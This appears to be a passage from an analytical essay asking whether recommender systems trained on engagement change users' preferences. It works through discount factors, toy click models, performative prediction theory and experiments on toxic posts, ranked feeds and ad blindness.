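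Performance gains also don't show whether training selects for changing users' preferences. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) reports that a model trained on the discounted sum of rewards within a session did better, on estimates from logged data, than models trained with supervised objectives. Choosing better items to show early in the session could produce that gain without changing anyone's preferences. The sum also excludes anything a user does after the session ends.

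Even when the sum doesn't stop, γ may be too small for slow changes. If each step is one recommendation and γ = 0.9, a click a hundred recommendations later has a weight of about 0.00003. In the earlier example, an invented user's tastes shift after 100 extreme videos, and the user then makes ten extra clicks over the next 10,000 recommendations. The last extreme video would get credit for 0.009 of a click at γ = 0.9 and about six clicks at γ = 0.9999. The effect of γ also depends on how long a step is. If each step is a whole day, a γ of 0.9 still gives a click one week later about half its full weight.

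The period over which a system's score counts rewards matters more than whether the system plans several recommendations at once. The method in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) scores one recommendation at a time, by the reward expected from the user over their whole remaining lifetime on the service if the existing policy makes all the other recommendations. The paper shows that improving the policy this way still amounts to following a long-horizon policy gradient.

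*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons why changing users' preferences might increase engagement. A service may have more content to offer for some preferences than for others, and people with a strong preference for one kind of content may engage more than people who are fairly neutral. In the paper's simulation, long-horizon training drove users' preferences towards a single spot, and a myopic policy pushed them towards the same spot less strongly.

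The second result is a warning that users' preferences can change even when training doesn't select for changing them. The myopic policy got no credit for anything its users did later, yet their preferences still changed. They changed more under long-horizon training, as we would expect if the carry-over term had responded to the users' malleability. But the simulated users changed according to rules written for the experiment, so we can't infer from the result how malleable real users are.

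### Two items, two cases

A small example separates the two explanations more clearly. A recommender repeatedly shows a user either a mild item or an extreme one, such as a politically centrist article or a politically extreme one. The user clicks on mild items 10% of the time throughout. Seeing one extreme item permanently changes the user's preferences, and after that they click on extreme items 20% of the time. The example has two cases, which differ only in how often the user clicks on the first extreme item.

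To compare always showing extreme items with always showing mild ones, we can multiply the discounted sum of clicks by (1 − γ). This turns it into a weighted average of clicks per step. If *f* is the click rate for the first extreme item, the average for extreme items is

(1 − γ)*f* + 0.20γ

and the average for mild items is 0.10 whatever γ is. Without the preference effect, the average for extreme items would simply be *f*.

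| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate, first extreme item | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Click rate, later extreme items | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Click rate, mild items | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lead of extreme items at γ = 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Lead at γ = 0.9 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Lead at γ = 0.9 without the preference effect | 0.02 | −0.02 |

In Case A, extreme items win at every value of γ, and they would still do so if they didn't change anyone's preferences. At γ = 0.9, their effect on preferences makes their lead more than four times as large, but it doesn't change the winner. This is the situation reallyeli had in mind when he guessed that training would select the same model anyway.

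In Case A, however, the preference effect accounts for 0.072 of the 0.092 lead, or 78%, at γ = 0.9. By Sober's definition, training therefore does select for changing preferences, even though the counterfactual test is negative. At γ = 0, the preference effect accounts for none of the lead.

In Case B, the first extreme item earns less immediate reward than the mild item (0.08 versus 0.10), so myopic training picks the mild item for anyone who hasn't yet seen an extreme one. Long-horizon training picks the extreme item when 0.08 + 0.12γ > 0.10, or γ > 1/6. Without the preference effect, the mild item is chosen at every γ. So by the counterfactual test, only Case B shows selection for changing preferences, and only under long-horizon training.

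*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a more dramatic version of Case B. An AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The system loses 100 points the first time it does so, but this turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and every later showing earns it 100 points. If the system maximises the sum of its rewards, each scored by what Bob wants at the time, its best policy over more than two steps is always to show them. The paper argues that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly have this kind of objective, since they count each click when it happens, regardless of what made the user willing to click.

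Gradient steps may not lead to the best policy. Suppose that in Case B the current policy never shows extreme items, even to users who have come to like them. Showing one to a new user then loses 0.02 clicks and gains none later, because the policy doesn't follow it up. The gradient points away from the extreme item although the best policy would show it. At γ = 0.9, this reverses once the policy shows changed users an extreme item more than about one time in 45. Training will probably pass this low threshold if the policy sometimes shows items at random to learn how people respond, since changed users click on extreme items twice as often as on mild ones.

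Under myopic training, the same random showings will change some users by accident. A myopic policy that can tell which users have changed will then show them extreme items, because doing so raises its score. So in Case B, myopic training doesn't reward the policy for changing users who haven't changed yet, but it also doesn't keep extreme items out of the feed.

A real article surely has a far weaker effect than doubling someone's click rate for life. A weaker or slower effect would raise the γ needed in Case B, but it would not change which option wins in Case A, because that depends only on the first click.

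### Predictable users and profitable users

Training for accurate predictions and training for clicks reward different things, and Russell's argument makes it easy to slide from one to the other.

Suppose a user clicks on some kind of item with probability *q*, and the model knows *q*. The average log loss is then −*q* log *q* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*). With natural logarithms, this is 0.693 nats at *q* = 0.5 and 0.325 nats at both *q* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.9. A user who clicks 10% of the time is therefore exactly as easy to predict as one who clicks 90% of the time, even though the click reward is nine times as high for the user who clicks more.

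So if training did somehow reward a click predictor for making its users more predictable, the predictor might well make them click *less*. At a click rate of 1%, about the most that Narayanan reports for most platforms, the log loss is 0.056. At 5%, roughly TikTok's rate, it is 0.199. A company would welcome a rise from the first rate to the second, but its click predictor's loss would more than triple. Below a click rate of 50%, log loss falls as clicks become rarer, so the predictor would score best with users who have lost interest.

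Predictability and profit go together when a user's clicks are concentrated on certain kinds of post, as in the repaired version of premise 4. Compare two users who would each click on 5% of a random selection of posts. One clicks on 5% of every kind of post. The other clicks on half the posts about one topic and on nothing else, and posts about that topic make up a tenth of the total. Over the random selection, the log loss is 0.199 for the first user and only 0.069 for the second. The second user is also far more valuable, because the recommender can show only posts about that topic and get clicks on half of them.

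Once it does so, however, the log loss on the posts this user sees rises to 0.693, the highest possible for a model that knows the true rates. Clicks have risen tenfold, but whether the user will click on any given post is now as unpredictable as a coin toss. Russell's mechanism therefore can't rest on a pressure towards predictability as such. It needs training that counts clicks, including later ones, and distinguishes which changes in a user lead to more of them.

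### When predictions change the data

Ordinary training for accuracy can't reward a model for making users predictable, because it holds the data fixed. A branch of machine learning theory studies what happens when the data change in response to the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which started the field, calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Recommendations that shape preferences are another of the paper's examples.

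Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of data that results from putting the model with parameters *θ* to use, and let ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) be the model's loss on a data point *Z*. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the data, so the gradient has two terms. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, write it as

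∇PR(*θ*) = E[∇ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)] + E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) ∇log *p*(*Z*; *θ*)]

where *p*(*Z*; *θ*) is how likely the data point is under *D*(*θ*). The left term is the ordinary training gradient. The right term is the derivative through the data distribution, and following it downhill makes data with a low loss more common. This is where a predictor would get credit for changing its users into people it can predict. It plays much the same part for prediction as the carry-over term plays for a policy.

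Companies usually deal with shifting data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the data the last one produced. Repeated retraining doesn't account for the model's effect on users, because each round fits the model to fixed data and so leaves out the right-hand term. If retraining converges, it converges to what Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable model, which is the best model for the data it produces. This is generally different from a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest performative risk of any model.

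Their example is a biased coin, which we can recast as clicks on articles. Let *X* be +1 for articles that favour one party and −1 for articles that favour the other. The model predicts that a user will click with probability 1/2 + *θX*. The user actually clicks with probability 1/2 + *μX* + *εθX*, where *μ* is the user's original leaning and *ε* is how strongly the predictions affect behaviour. The loss is the squared error. We set *μ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.2.

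Without any feedback, the user clicks on 60% of one kind of article and 40% of the other, and the best model has *θ* = *μ* = 0.1. Deploying that model moves the click rates to 62% and 38%. Repeated retraining gives *θ* = 0.12, then 0.124, and converges to *μ*/(1 − *ε*) = 0.125, where the predictions of 62.5% and 37.5% are exactly right. The user has become more partisan, although no training step rewarded a model for causing this.

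The performatively optimal model has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*), or about 0.167. It predicts 66.7% for articles on which the user clicks 63.3% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the model's average loss here because it makes the user's clicks more lopsided, and lopsided clicks are easier to predict. This effect is very close to what Russell describes, and retraining leaves it out. The gain is small, with squared error falling by less than half a percent, from 0.2344 to 0.2333.

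Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss is smooth and curves steeply enough, and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. Otherwise the model can jump back and forth forever. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half and 0 whenever it predicts a half or more, so each new model is wrong in the opposite direction to the last. They prove similar results for a procedure that takes a single gradient step on each new batch of data, which is closer to how engineers update large models.

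They also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. This guarantee can be empty, so it doesn't always narrow the gap between ordinary retraining and selection for changing users. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the stable model is the *worst* one. With numbers chosen for simplicity, the loss is −*θz* + *θ*²/2 and the data point *z* is always 0.75*θ*. Retraining multiplies *θ* by 0.75 each time, which shrinks it towards zero. The performative risk is −0.25*θ*², which is highest at zero, so every round of retraining raises it. At every step, moving *θ* away from zero would lower the risk by changing the data, but retraining moves it the other way.

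In another of their examples, the outcomes scale with whatever the model predicts, and every model is stable, so retraining on the resulting data leaves the model where it started. If a recommender's users adapted like this, they could end up extreme or moderate depending on the first model, and training wouldn't push them in either direction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. An accurate recommender may therefore have changed its users a good deal, and checking its predictions wouldn't reveal this.

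The original convergence proofs need a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which neural networks rarely provide. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this requirement by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter which models came before it, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). This is a bigger problem for feeds, because how people respond to a model depends on what earlier models have shown them over the years. Later work lets the data depend on past data as well, and gives conditions under which retraining still converges, this time to a stable pair of a model and a population.

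The distinction between the two gradient terms still holds despite these complications, and the missing term has to be added deliberately. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) describes a method that does this by comparing the data from several successive models, estimating how the distribution moves as the parameters change, and adding the resulting term to the ordinary gradient. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) splits the gradient the same way and also has to estimate how the data respond, because the engineers don't know this beforehand. Estimating the response takes a long time when a population changes slowly. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that few researchers have run real-world experiments on performative prediction, partly because people can take years to respond to a model.

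## Whether extreme content wins clicks immediately

In the two-item example above, extreme items won on immediate clicks alone in Case A, but in Case B they won only if later clicks counted too. To find out which case real posts resemble, researchers have to randomly vary what people see and record their immediate responses.

Comparing the posts that people happened to see can mislead. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that hostility towards the opposing political side was associated with more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, but they call this result correlational, and they could not tell who was engaging. People may have followed accounts that post this sort of thing. The platform's selection of posts can also distort the comparison. If a platform penalizes misleading posts in its ranking, a misleading post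 has to be more clickable than an accurate one to reach people. The misleading posts people see will then get more clicks on average, even if the two kinds are equally clickable in the pool the platform chose from.

### Headlines with random wording

The website Upworthy used to test different headlines for the same story on random visitors. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 22,743 of these trials, covering about 105,000 versions of the stories. They found that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. Visitors clicked on about 1.5% of the headlines they saw (5.7 million clicks from 370 million showings), so a negative word added roughly one click per 2,800 showings.

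This is clean evidence of an immediate advantage. Visitors saw headlines at random and either clicked or didn't, so a headline had hardly any time to change anyone's preferences. But the advantage is tiny, and a headline with a gloomy word in it is far from extreme content. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer to politics. In 43,932 randomly tested headlines from the same site, the effects of negativity and of words that make group identities salient added up. Even so, a headline can mention women or Republicans without being hostile to either.

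### Hiding toxic posts

Toxic posts seem to have a much larger advantage. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) showed posts to 4,120 people in an online survey and let them click to see the comments. People who got more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click, an increase of 18% relative to the average, even though clicking took time and earned them nothing. As with the headlines, the effect appeared in one sitting, so a gradual change in taste can't explain it.

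The same researchers ran a field experiment with 742 people, most of them recruited through Twitter ads. Each participant installed a browser extension that only recorded their activity for the first two weeks. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a random half of the participants. A classifier estimated what fraction of human raters would call each text toxic, meaning roughly "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, which cut the average toxicity of what that half saw by 73%.

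Given that definition, one might have expected people to stay longer once the toxic posts were gone. Mostly they did less:

| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of content hidden | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Active time | −9.2% | no clear change | −6.8% |
| Posts and comments loaded, including hidden ones | −23% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Times a user opened a post's comments | −24% | −13% | not measured |
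| Likes, posts and reposts | −10% (weak evidence) | no clear change | rise (weak evidence) |

The extension could hide only text, so on YouTube it removed comments but not videos. We therefore can't tell from the YouTube column whether extreme videos attract viewers.

In a six-week experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts had a stable effect on engagement from week to week, which suggests that most of the effect was immediate. If toxic posts raised engagement mainly by gradually changing people's tastes, hiding them should have mattered more in the sixth week than in the first. However, six weeks may be too short for a slow change to appear.

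They also found larger effects among people whose feeds had been more toxic to begin with. A personalised recommender can send toxic posts mainly to the people who respond to them, in which case the posts' average advantage across all users understates their advantage among the users who get them.

### Doubts about the size of the effect

The Facebook result is oddly large. Participants loaded about 71 posts and comments a day on Facebook, so the extension was hiding three or four of them. Yet they loaded 16.5 fewer a day, even with hidden items counted as loaded. To explain that drop, hiding one item would have to stop people from loading nearly five others. Two-thirds of the drop was in the main feed, so toxic posts drawing people into long comment threads would not explain most of it. It is also strange that the number of items loaded fell by 23% when time spent fell by only 9%.

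The statistical evidence, which comes from 742 people, is also less secure than it looks in the table. The main analysis treats the data as a long series of days and allows for events that affect many people at once. An alternative analysis allows each person's days to resemble one another in any way. In that analysis, the drop in the overall engagement index was significant only at the 10% level for the three platforms together, though still at the 5% level for Facebook.

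We also can't be sure who dropped out, because the researchers had to infer this from whether a browser was still active. They analysed only those who stayed to the end. About 12.5% of the control group left, against 9% of the group for whom toxic posts were hidden. The difference isn't statistically significant, and neither earlier time online nor earlier exposure to toxicity predicted who would leave. But if the extra people who left the control group were losing interest anyway, excluding them makes that group look more engaged than it was.

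The experiment also lacked a group whose extension hid harmless posts at random, so some of the effect could come from disrupting the feed, whichever posts were hidden. The researchers answer that other people's experiments have changed what Facebook shows without reducing time spent there, and that their own survey gave a similar result without any feed to disrupt. The second answer is stronger. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues kept their conclusions when they revised the paper in May 2026. The direction of the effect is probably right, but the 23% figure is harder to believe.

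A larger experiment had more mixed results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension to study 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. One group got the normal ranking. The other five got feeds that favoured "prosocial" material in different ways, for instance by moving up compassionate or curious posts, by also moving down insulting ones, or by inserting news from credible sources. Across these five groups, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

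These numbers don't isolate the effect of toxic posts, since most of the five feeds promoted or added content instead of removing it, and a good news story may hold people's attention as well as an insult does. The numbers do show that a platform's own ranking doesn't necessarily keep people there longest, and that other posts may compete with hostile ones for attention better than the survey suggests.

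### Clicks, likes and replies

The bottom two rows of the table show that hiding toxic posts clearly reduced how often people opened the comments but had no clear effect on how often they liked or reposted things. Nobody else can see them open the comments, but others may take a like or repost as an endorsement. An experiment by Piccardi and colleagues on Twitter fits this pattern. When they moved posts hostile to the other political side lower in the feed, people went on liking and sharing as much as before, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

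Whether toxic content has an advantage depends on which actions a recommender counts and how much weight it gives each one. In the weights X published in August, a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like. That could matter a good deal if people mostly like what they agree with and reply to what annoys them.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and independence, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values (an average rank correlation of 0.30). From those accounts' posts, the "For You" feed tended to pick ones that didn't match (−0.15). The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values well, but the ones they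 replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation for replies was slightly negative.

Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm learns from the replies to show those people more such posts. They say that nobody has yet tested this causally. The data on individual behaviour are also limited, covering 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of these, as they did of engagement overall, there were only about 65. A post at odds with someone's values also needn't be extreme, since it may just be about following rules.

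If the loop does exist, it can continue without changing anyone's preferences, because a person who always argues with posts of a certain kind, and always will, provides enough replies to sustain it.

### What ranked feeds show

Milli and colleagues studied exposure, not clicks. In February 2023, they had 806 Twitter users install an extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked each participant about all of these tweets in random order. The study compared the two timelines for the same person at the same moment and did not assign anyone to use one or the other over time.

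Tweets in the ranked timeline had a stronger partisan leaning (by 0.24 standard deviations) and expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (also by 0.24). They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations over all tweets and 0.75 over political ones. These figures are based on readers' judgments of the tweets, and GPT-4's judgments gave similar results.

This shows that Twitter's ranking favoured hostile and partisan tweets, beyond the effect of whom people chose to follow, but not why. Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, so the obvious explanation is that hostile tweets got more immediate engagement, but the researchers didn't measure clicks. The participants were also existing Twitter users, and some may have acquired a taste for such tweets from earlier versions of the feed. The algorithm influences the chronological timeline too, because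 people tend to follow accounts it has shown them and writers learn what it promotes, so the comparison may understate what ranking has done over the years.

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 suggest that engagement ranking does not always favour political content. Working with Meta, the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues switched randomly chosen users to chronological feeds for three months around the US election. The share of political content was higher in these feeds than in the ranked ones, by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram. The share of political news on Facebook was 40% higher.

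But political content isn't the same as extreme content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that the ranked feeds in the same experiments exposed people to more uncivil content. Ranking seems to have given people less politics but more rudeness. Perhaps most political posts interest people less than personal posts, such as a friend's wedding photos, while rude posts do well whatever their subject.

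Companies also demote some of the content people click on, so a feed can show less of it than clicks alone would predict. Facebook demotes posts that beg for likes, headlines that exaggerate or withhold information, and links to pages full of ads. A leaked internal analysis from 2019 found that Facebook's ranking model predicted significantly more engagement for low-quality content. The low share of political content in Meta's ranked feeds could therefore reflect low engagement, deliberate demotion, or both.

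There is less evidence on short video. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues mention an experiment by Kalra (2024) on a TikTok-like platform in India, where algorithmic ranking raised both engagement and exposure to uncivil content, similar to the results from Facebook and Instagram. On such a platform the next video usually starts without a click, so the immediate signal is mostly how long people watch. A shocking video might hold viewers a few seconds longer, but we can't tell from the headline and comment experiments whether it does.

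### Clicking on things one doesn't want

A feed can fill up with things its users say they dislike without first changing their preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model of how this can happen and compares the problem to a bowl of potato chips at a party. If a guest empties the bowl, the host can't tell from the number of chips eaten whether the guest wants a refill or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

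In the model, two systems share control of a user browsing a series of items. System 1 is impulsive. Each item appeals to it with probability *p*, and when one does, the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. While system 2 is interested, it gets an average value *v* from each item, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Viewing any item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

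System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, system 1 keeps the user going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which are worth nothing to system 2. If the session is worth starting at all, we get

Average length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *Wp*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *q* = 0.9, *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, so that system 2 wants about ten items. The platform then tries out content with more and more impulsive appeal:

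| *p* | Items per session | Net value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19, if the user starts | −4 |

Engagement rises by more than a quarter from the first row to the second, while the user's benefit falls by three-quarters. In the third row, the user foresees, using system 2, that the session will do more harm than good, and stays away. The platform sees engagement rise steadily until the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why people who delete their accounts are often the heaviest users.

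The user's tastes are the same in every row, and only the content differs. If the platform went back to the first kind of content, the user would go back to the first kind of session. So if people regret the time they spent on a feed, or click on things other than what they say they want, that is not evidence that the feed has changed their preferences.

The evidence is mixed on whether people engage with extreme posts they would rather not see. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. People rated the ranked timeline slightly higher than the chronological one overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower than the chronological timeline's (by 0.18). This suggests that the ranking favoured political tweets that people engaged with but didn't want. When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by these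 answers, hostility fell, but almost all of the reduction was in hostility towards the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before, apparently because people were content to see them.

In their survey, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked how much money people would want for reading more posts of the same kind. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more money for a hateful post than for a neutral one. Profanity didn't change the amount, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a cleaner version.

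In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 664 desktop users. Hiding toxic posts for six weeks made the treated group 0.15 standard deviations more anxious and depressed than the controls, while hiding random posts had no such effect. They think people who stopped seeing toxic posts also lost touch with what their friends and political allies were arguing about, and measures of loneliness did go up.

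Some people who click on a nasty post may therefore not regret seeing it. A company that sells advertising may not care whether they do. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, such a company can profit from harmful content that keeps people on the platform. A company that sells subscriptions generally can't, because its users would pay less. In both models, the content can win without changing anyone's preferences.

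### Is the advantage large enough?

A small advantage in clicks can have a larger effect on a feed, because the feed shows only the top few of many candidate posts. Suppose a tenth of the posts available to someone are hostile, and the feed shows the top 1% by click rate. Suppose also that click rates vary widely, with their natural logarithms following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. (About a third of posts are then at least 2.7 times more clickable, or 2.7 times less, than a typical one.)

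If hostile posts get 2.3% more clicks than other posts, the increase found for one negative word, they will make up 10.6% of the feed instead of 10%, a change too small to notice. If they get 18% more, as in the survey on toxic posts, they will make up 14.6%. If click rates vary only half as much between posts, the same 18% advantage gives them about a fifth of the feed, because they compete with fewer posts that have very high click rates.

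Milli and colleagues found that tweets in Twitter's ranked feed were more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations. If a tenth of the chronological tweets had been hostile, and we take the standard deviation from tweet to tweet, that increase would bring the share to about 17%, roughly what an 18% click advantage would produce. The match is limited evidence, because the one-tenth figure is invented and opening the comments is only one of the actions that Twitter predicted. But it suggests that the immediate advantage of toxic posts is about large enough to account for the hostility in the ranked feed without any change in users' preferences.

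The case is weaker for extreme political views, which Russell was writing about, because none of these experiments randomly varied how far left or right a post was and then counted the first clicks. A polite essay in favour of abolishing private property is extreme without being toxic, and it may well get fewer clicks than a rude remark about a football manager. Twitter's ranking did favour more partisan tweets, but those tweets may also have been angrier, and the anger could have drawn the clicks. In Sober's terms, selection *for* angry tweets would then have resulted in selection *of* partisan ones.

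Even when toxic posts win on the first click, part of their lead could come from later clicks, as it did for the extreme item in Case A under long-horizon training. The first-click experiments show that immediate clicks are enough to explain the lead for some content, but they can't rule out that changes in users' preferences also contribute, if posts do change them.

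## Whether recommendations change what people want

The preference-shaping explanation holds only if seeing recommended items changes what people would choose, and if that change makes them easier to predict or more likely to click. Both effects are harder to observe than a first click, because people's behaviour changes for many reasons unrelated to their preferences.

### Preference, information, habit and supply

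Suppose a woman who watched one chess video a week last year now watches five a day. Her feed may have given her a taste for chess, but there are other possibilities:

| What changed | What happened to her | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | She has come to enjoy long games that used to bore her | Offered last year's menu, with the same information about each video, she picks chess more often than she did |
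| Information | She has found out that one commentator is very funny | A similar person picks his videos just as often after a friend mentions him |
| Habit | She lets the next video play on the train, and it is usually chess | She picks other things when the app makes her choose |
| Supply | Her feed offers fifty chess videos a day, where it used to offer ten a week | She still watches one in ten of the chess videos on offer |

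The supply of videos should be the easiest factor to check, because the company has a record of what it showed a user. But the share of those videos she watches can also be misleading. If the feed gets better at finding chess videos that suit her, she'll watch a larger share of them even if her tastes haven't changed.

A better method is to randomly assign people to two different feeds for a while, then give everyone the same feed. Any remaining difference in behavior must come from the people. That difference could be in preferences, information or habits, so to isolate preferences, the experimenter would also have to tell both groups the same facts and break the routines in which the habits formed.

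### The sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record friendly videos, most under half a minute long, telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the recommender ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

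During the campaign week, the treated group spent 14.75% *more* time on the app late at night and 2.2% more time overall. This is a large effect for one video among the 400 or so that the average user gets each day, especially as only 18% of the treated group got a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for about six weeks before the difference disappeared.

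The treated group also watched different things. Over those eight weeks they watched 8.8% more gaming videos than the control group. From a log of what people watched, one might easily conclude that the campaign had given them a taste for games. But the recommender was also showing them 6.8% more gaming videos. The number watched is the number recommended times the share of those that people watch, so we can split the increase:

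1.088 ≈ 1.068 × 1.019

Nearly four-fifths of the increase in viewing came from more videos being recommended, and the rest from people watching a slightly larger share of those recommendations. For celebrity videos, the number recommended rose by 2.1% and the number watched by 3.3%, so the additional recommendations account for about two-thirds of the increase.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities because it had rarely shown them anything related to celebrities. The reminders made it show them such content, people responded, and it kept recommending similar content after the campaign ended. On this account, the recommender learned about preferences the users already had.

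The main rival explanation is that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrity culture. If so, people should have become keener on related kinds of video in particular. The kinds that had tended to appear in celebrity fans' feeds did gain the most recommendations, but the share that people watched rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrities. The treated users also watched no more live streams, which come from a separate part of the app, so they don't seem to have grown fonder of the platform in general. Luo and colleagues admit that they can't fully exclude this.

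Another explanation is that the treated users were awake later. The recommender takes the time of day into account. If people watch more gaming and less news at three in the morning, a group that stays up later will get more gaming and less news, even if the recommender has learned nothing about its users. This might explain why recommendations of gaming videos rose three times as much as recommendations of celebrity videos, which would be odd if the recommender had learned about users' interest in celebrities. Staying up late could also have become a habit. Luo and colleagues' other evidence for learning is that the share of celebrity videos grew most in the feeds of people who had previously received a moderate number of them, but the differences between these groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

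So the mechanism is uncertain, but neither account needs anyone to have acquired a taste for games.

At Netflix, too, a recommendation can change what people watch today without changing what they like. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors worked for the company, models the choices of two million American subscribers among about 7,000 titles. It estimates that recommending a title to an average subscriber triples the chance that they watch it. People who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than an average person who isn't, but this tripling accounts for only 6.8% of the gap. About 51% exists because they were more likely to watch the title anyway, and 42% because a recommendation has more effect on the people Netflix targets than on the average subscriber.

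Most of the data came from Netflix's ordinary operation rather than from experiments, although the model's predictions of which titles replace which agreed well with a randomised experiment (a correlation of 0.86). A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the model infers a subscriber's current tastes from everything they have watched so far, which earlier recommendations influenced. If last year's home page turned somebody into a fan of crime dramas, the model would count them as a person who likes crime dramas anyway.

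### Readiness to click

Google has measured whether the ads beside its search results make people more or less inclined to click on ads in future. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe this work in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. People can learn to ignore ads, which they call ads blindness, or learn to notice them.

An ordinary A/B test, which gives two random groups different versions of a product, can't answer this. Write *c*(*X*, *Y*) for the click rate of people who see version *X* today and have seen version *Y* for the past few months. After a long test, the company can compare *c*(*B*, *B*) with *c*(*A*, *A*). But the difference between them mixes two effects:

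Menu effect = *c*(*B*, *A*) − *c*(*A*, *A*)

User effect = *c*(*B*, *B*) − *c*(*B*, *A*)

We want to measure the user effect, but Hohnhold and colleagues found that it is often much smaller than the menu effect. A small seasonal change in the menu effect can completely hide the user effect, and they found it basically impossible to correct for this statistically.

To solve this problem, Google gives both groups version *A* after the test and compares *c*(*A*, *B*) with *c*(*A*, *A*). The ads now come from the same system, so any difference in clicking is due to what people saw in the preceding months. To track the change as it happens, Google can also give version *B* for one day to a random sample of people who have always had version *A*, drawing a new sample each day. It then subtracts this sample's click rate, *c*(*B*, *A*), from the click rate of the people who have had *B* all along.

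Suppose people click on 10% of ads under *A*, newcomers to *B* click on 12%, and people who have had *B* for three months click on 11%. An ordinary test would find that *B* raises the click rate by one percentage point, which is the two points gained from the new ads minus the one point lost as users grow more reluctant to click.

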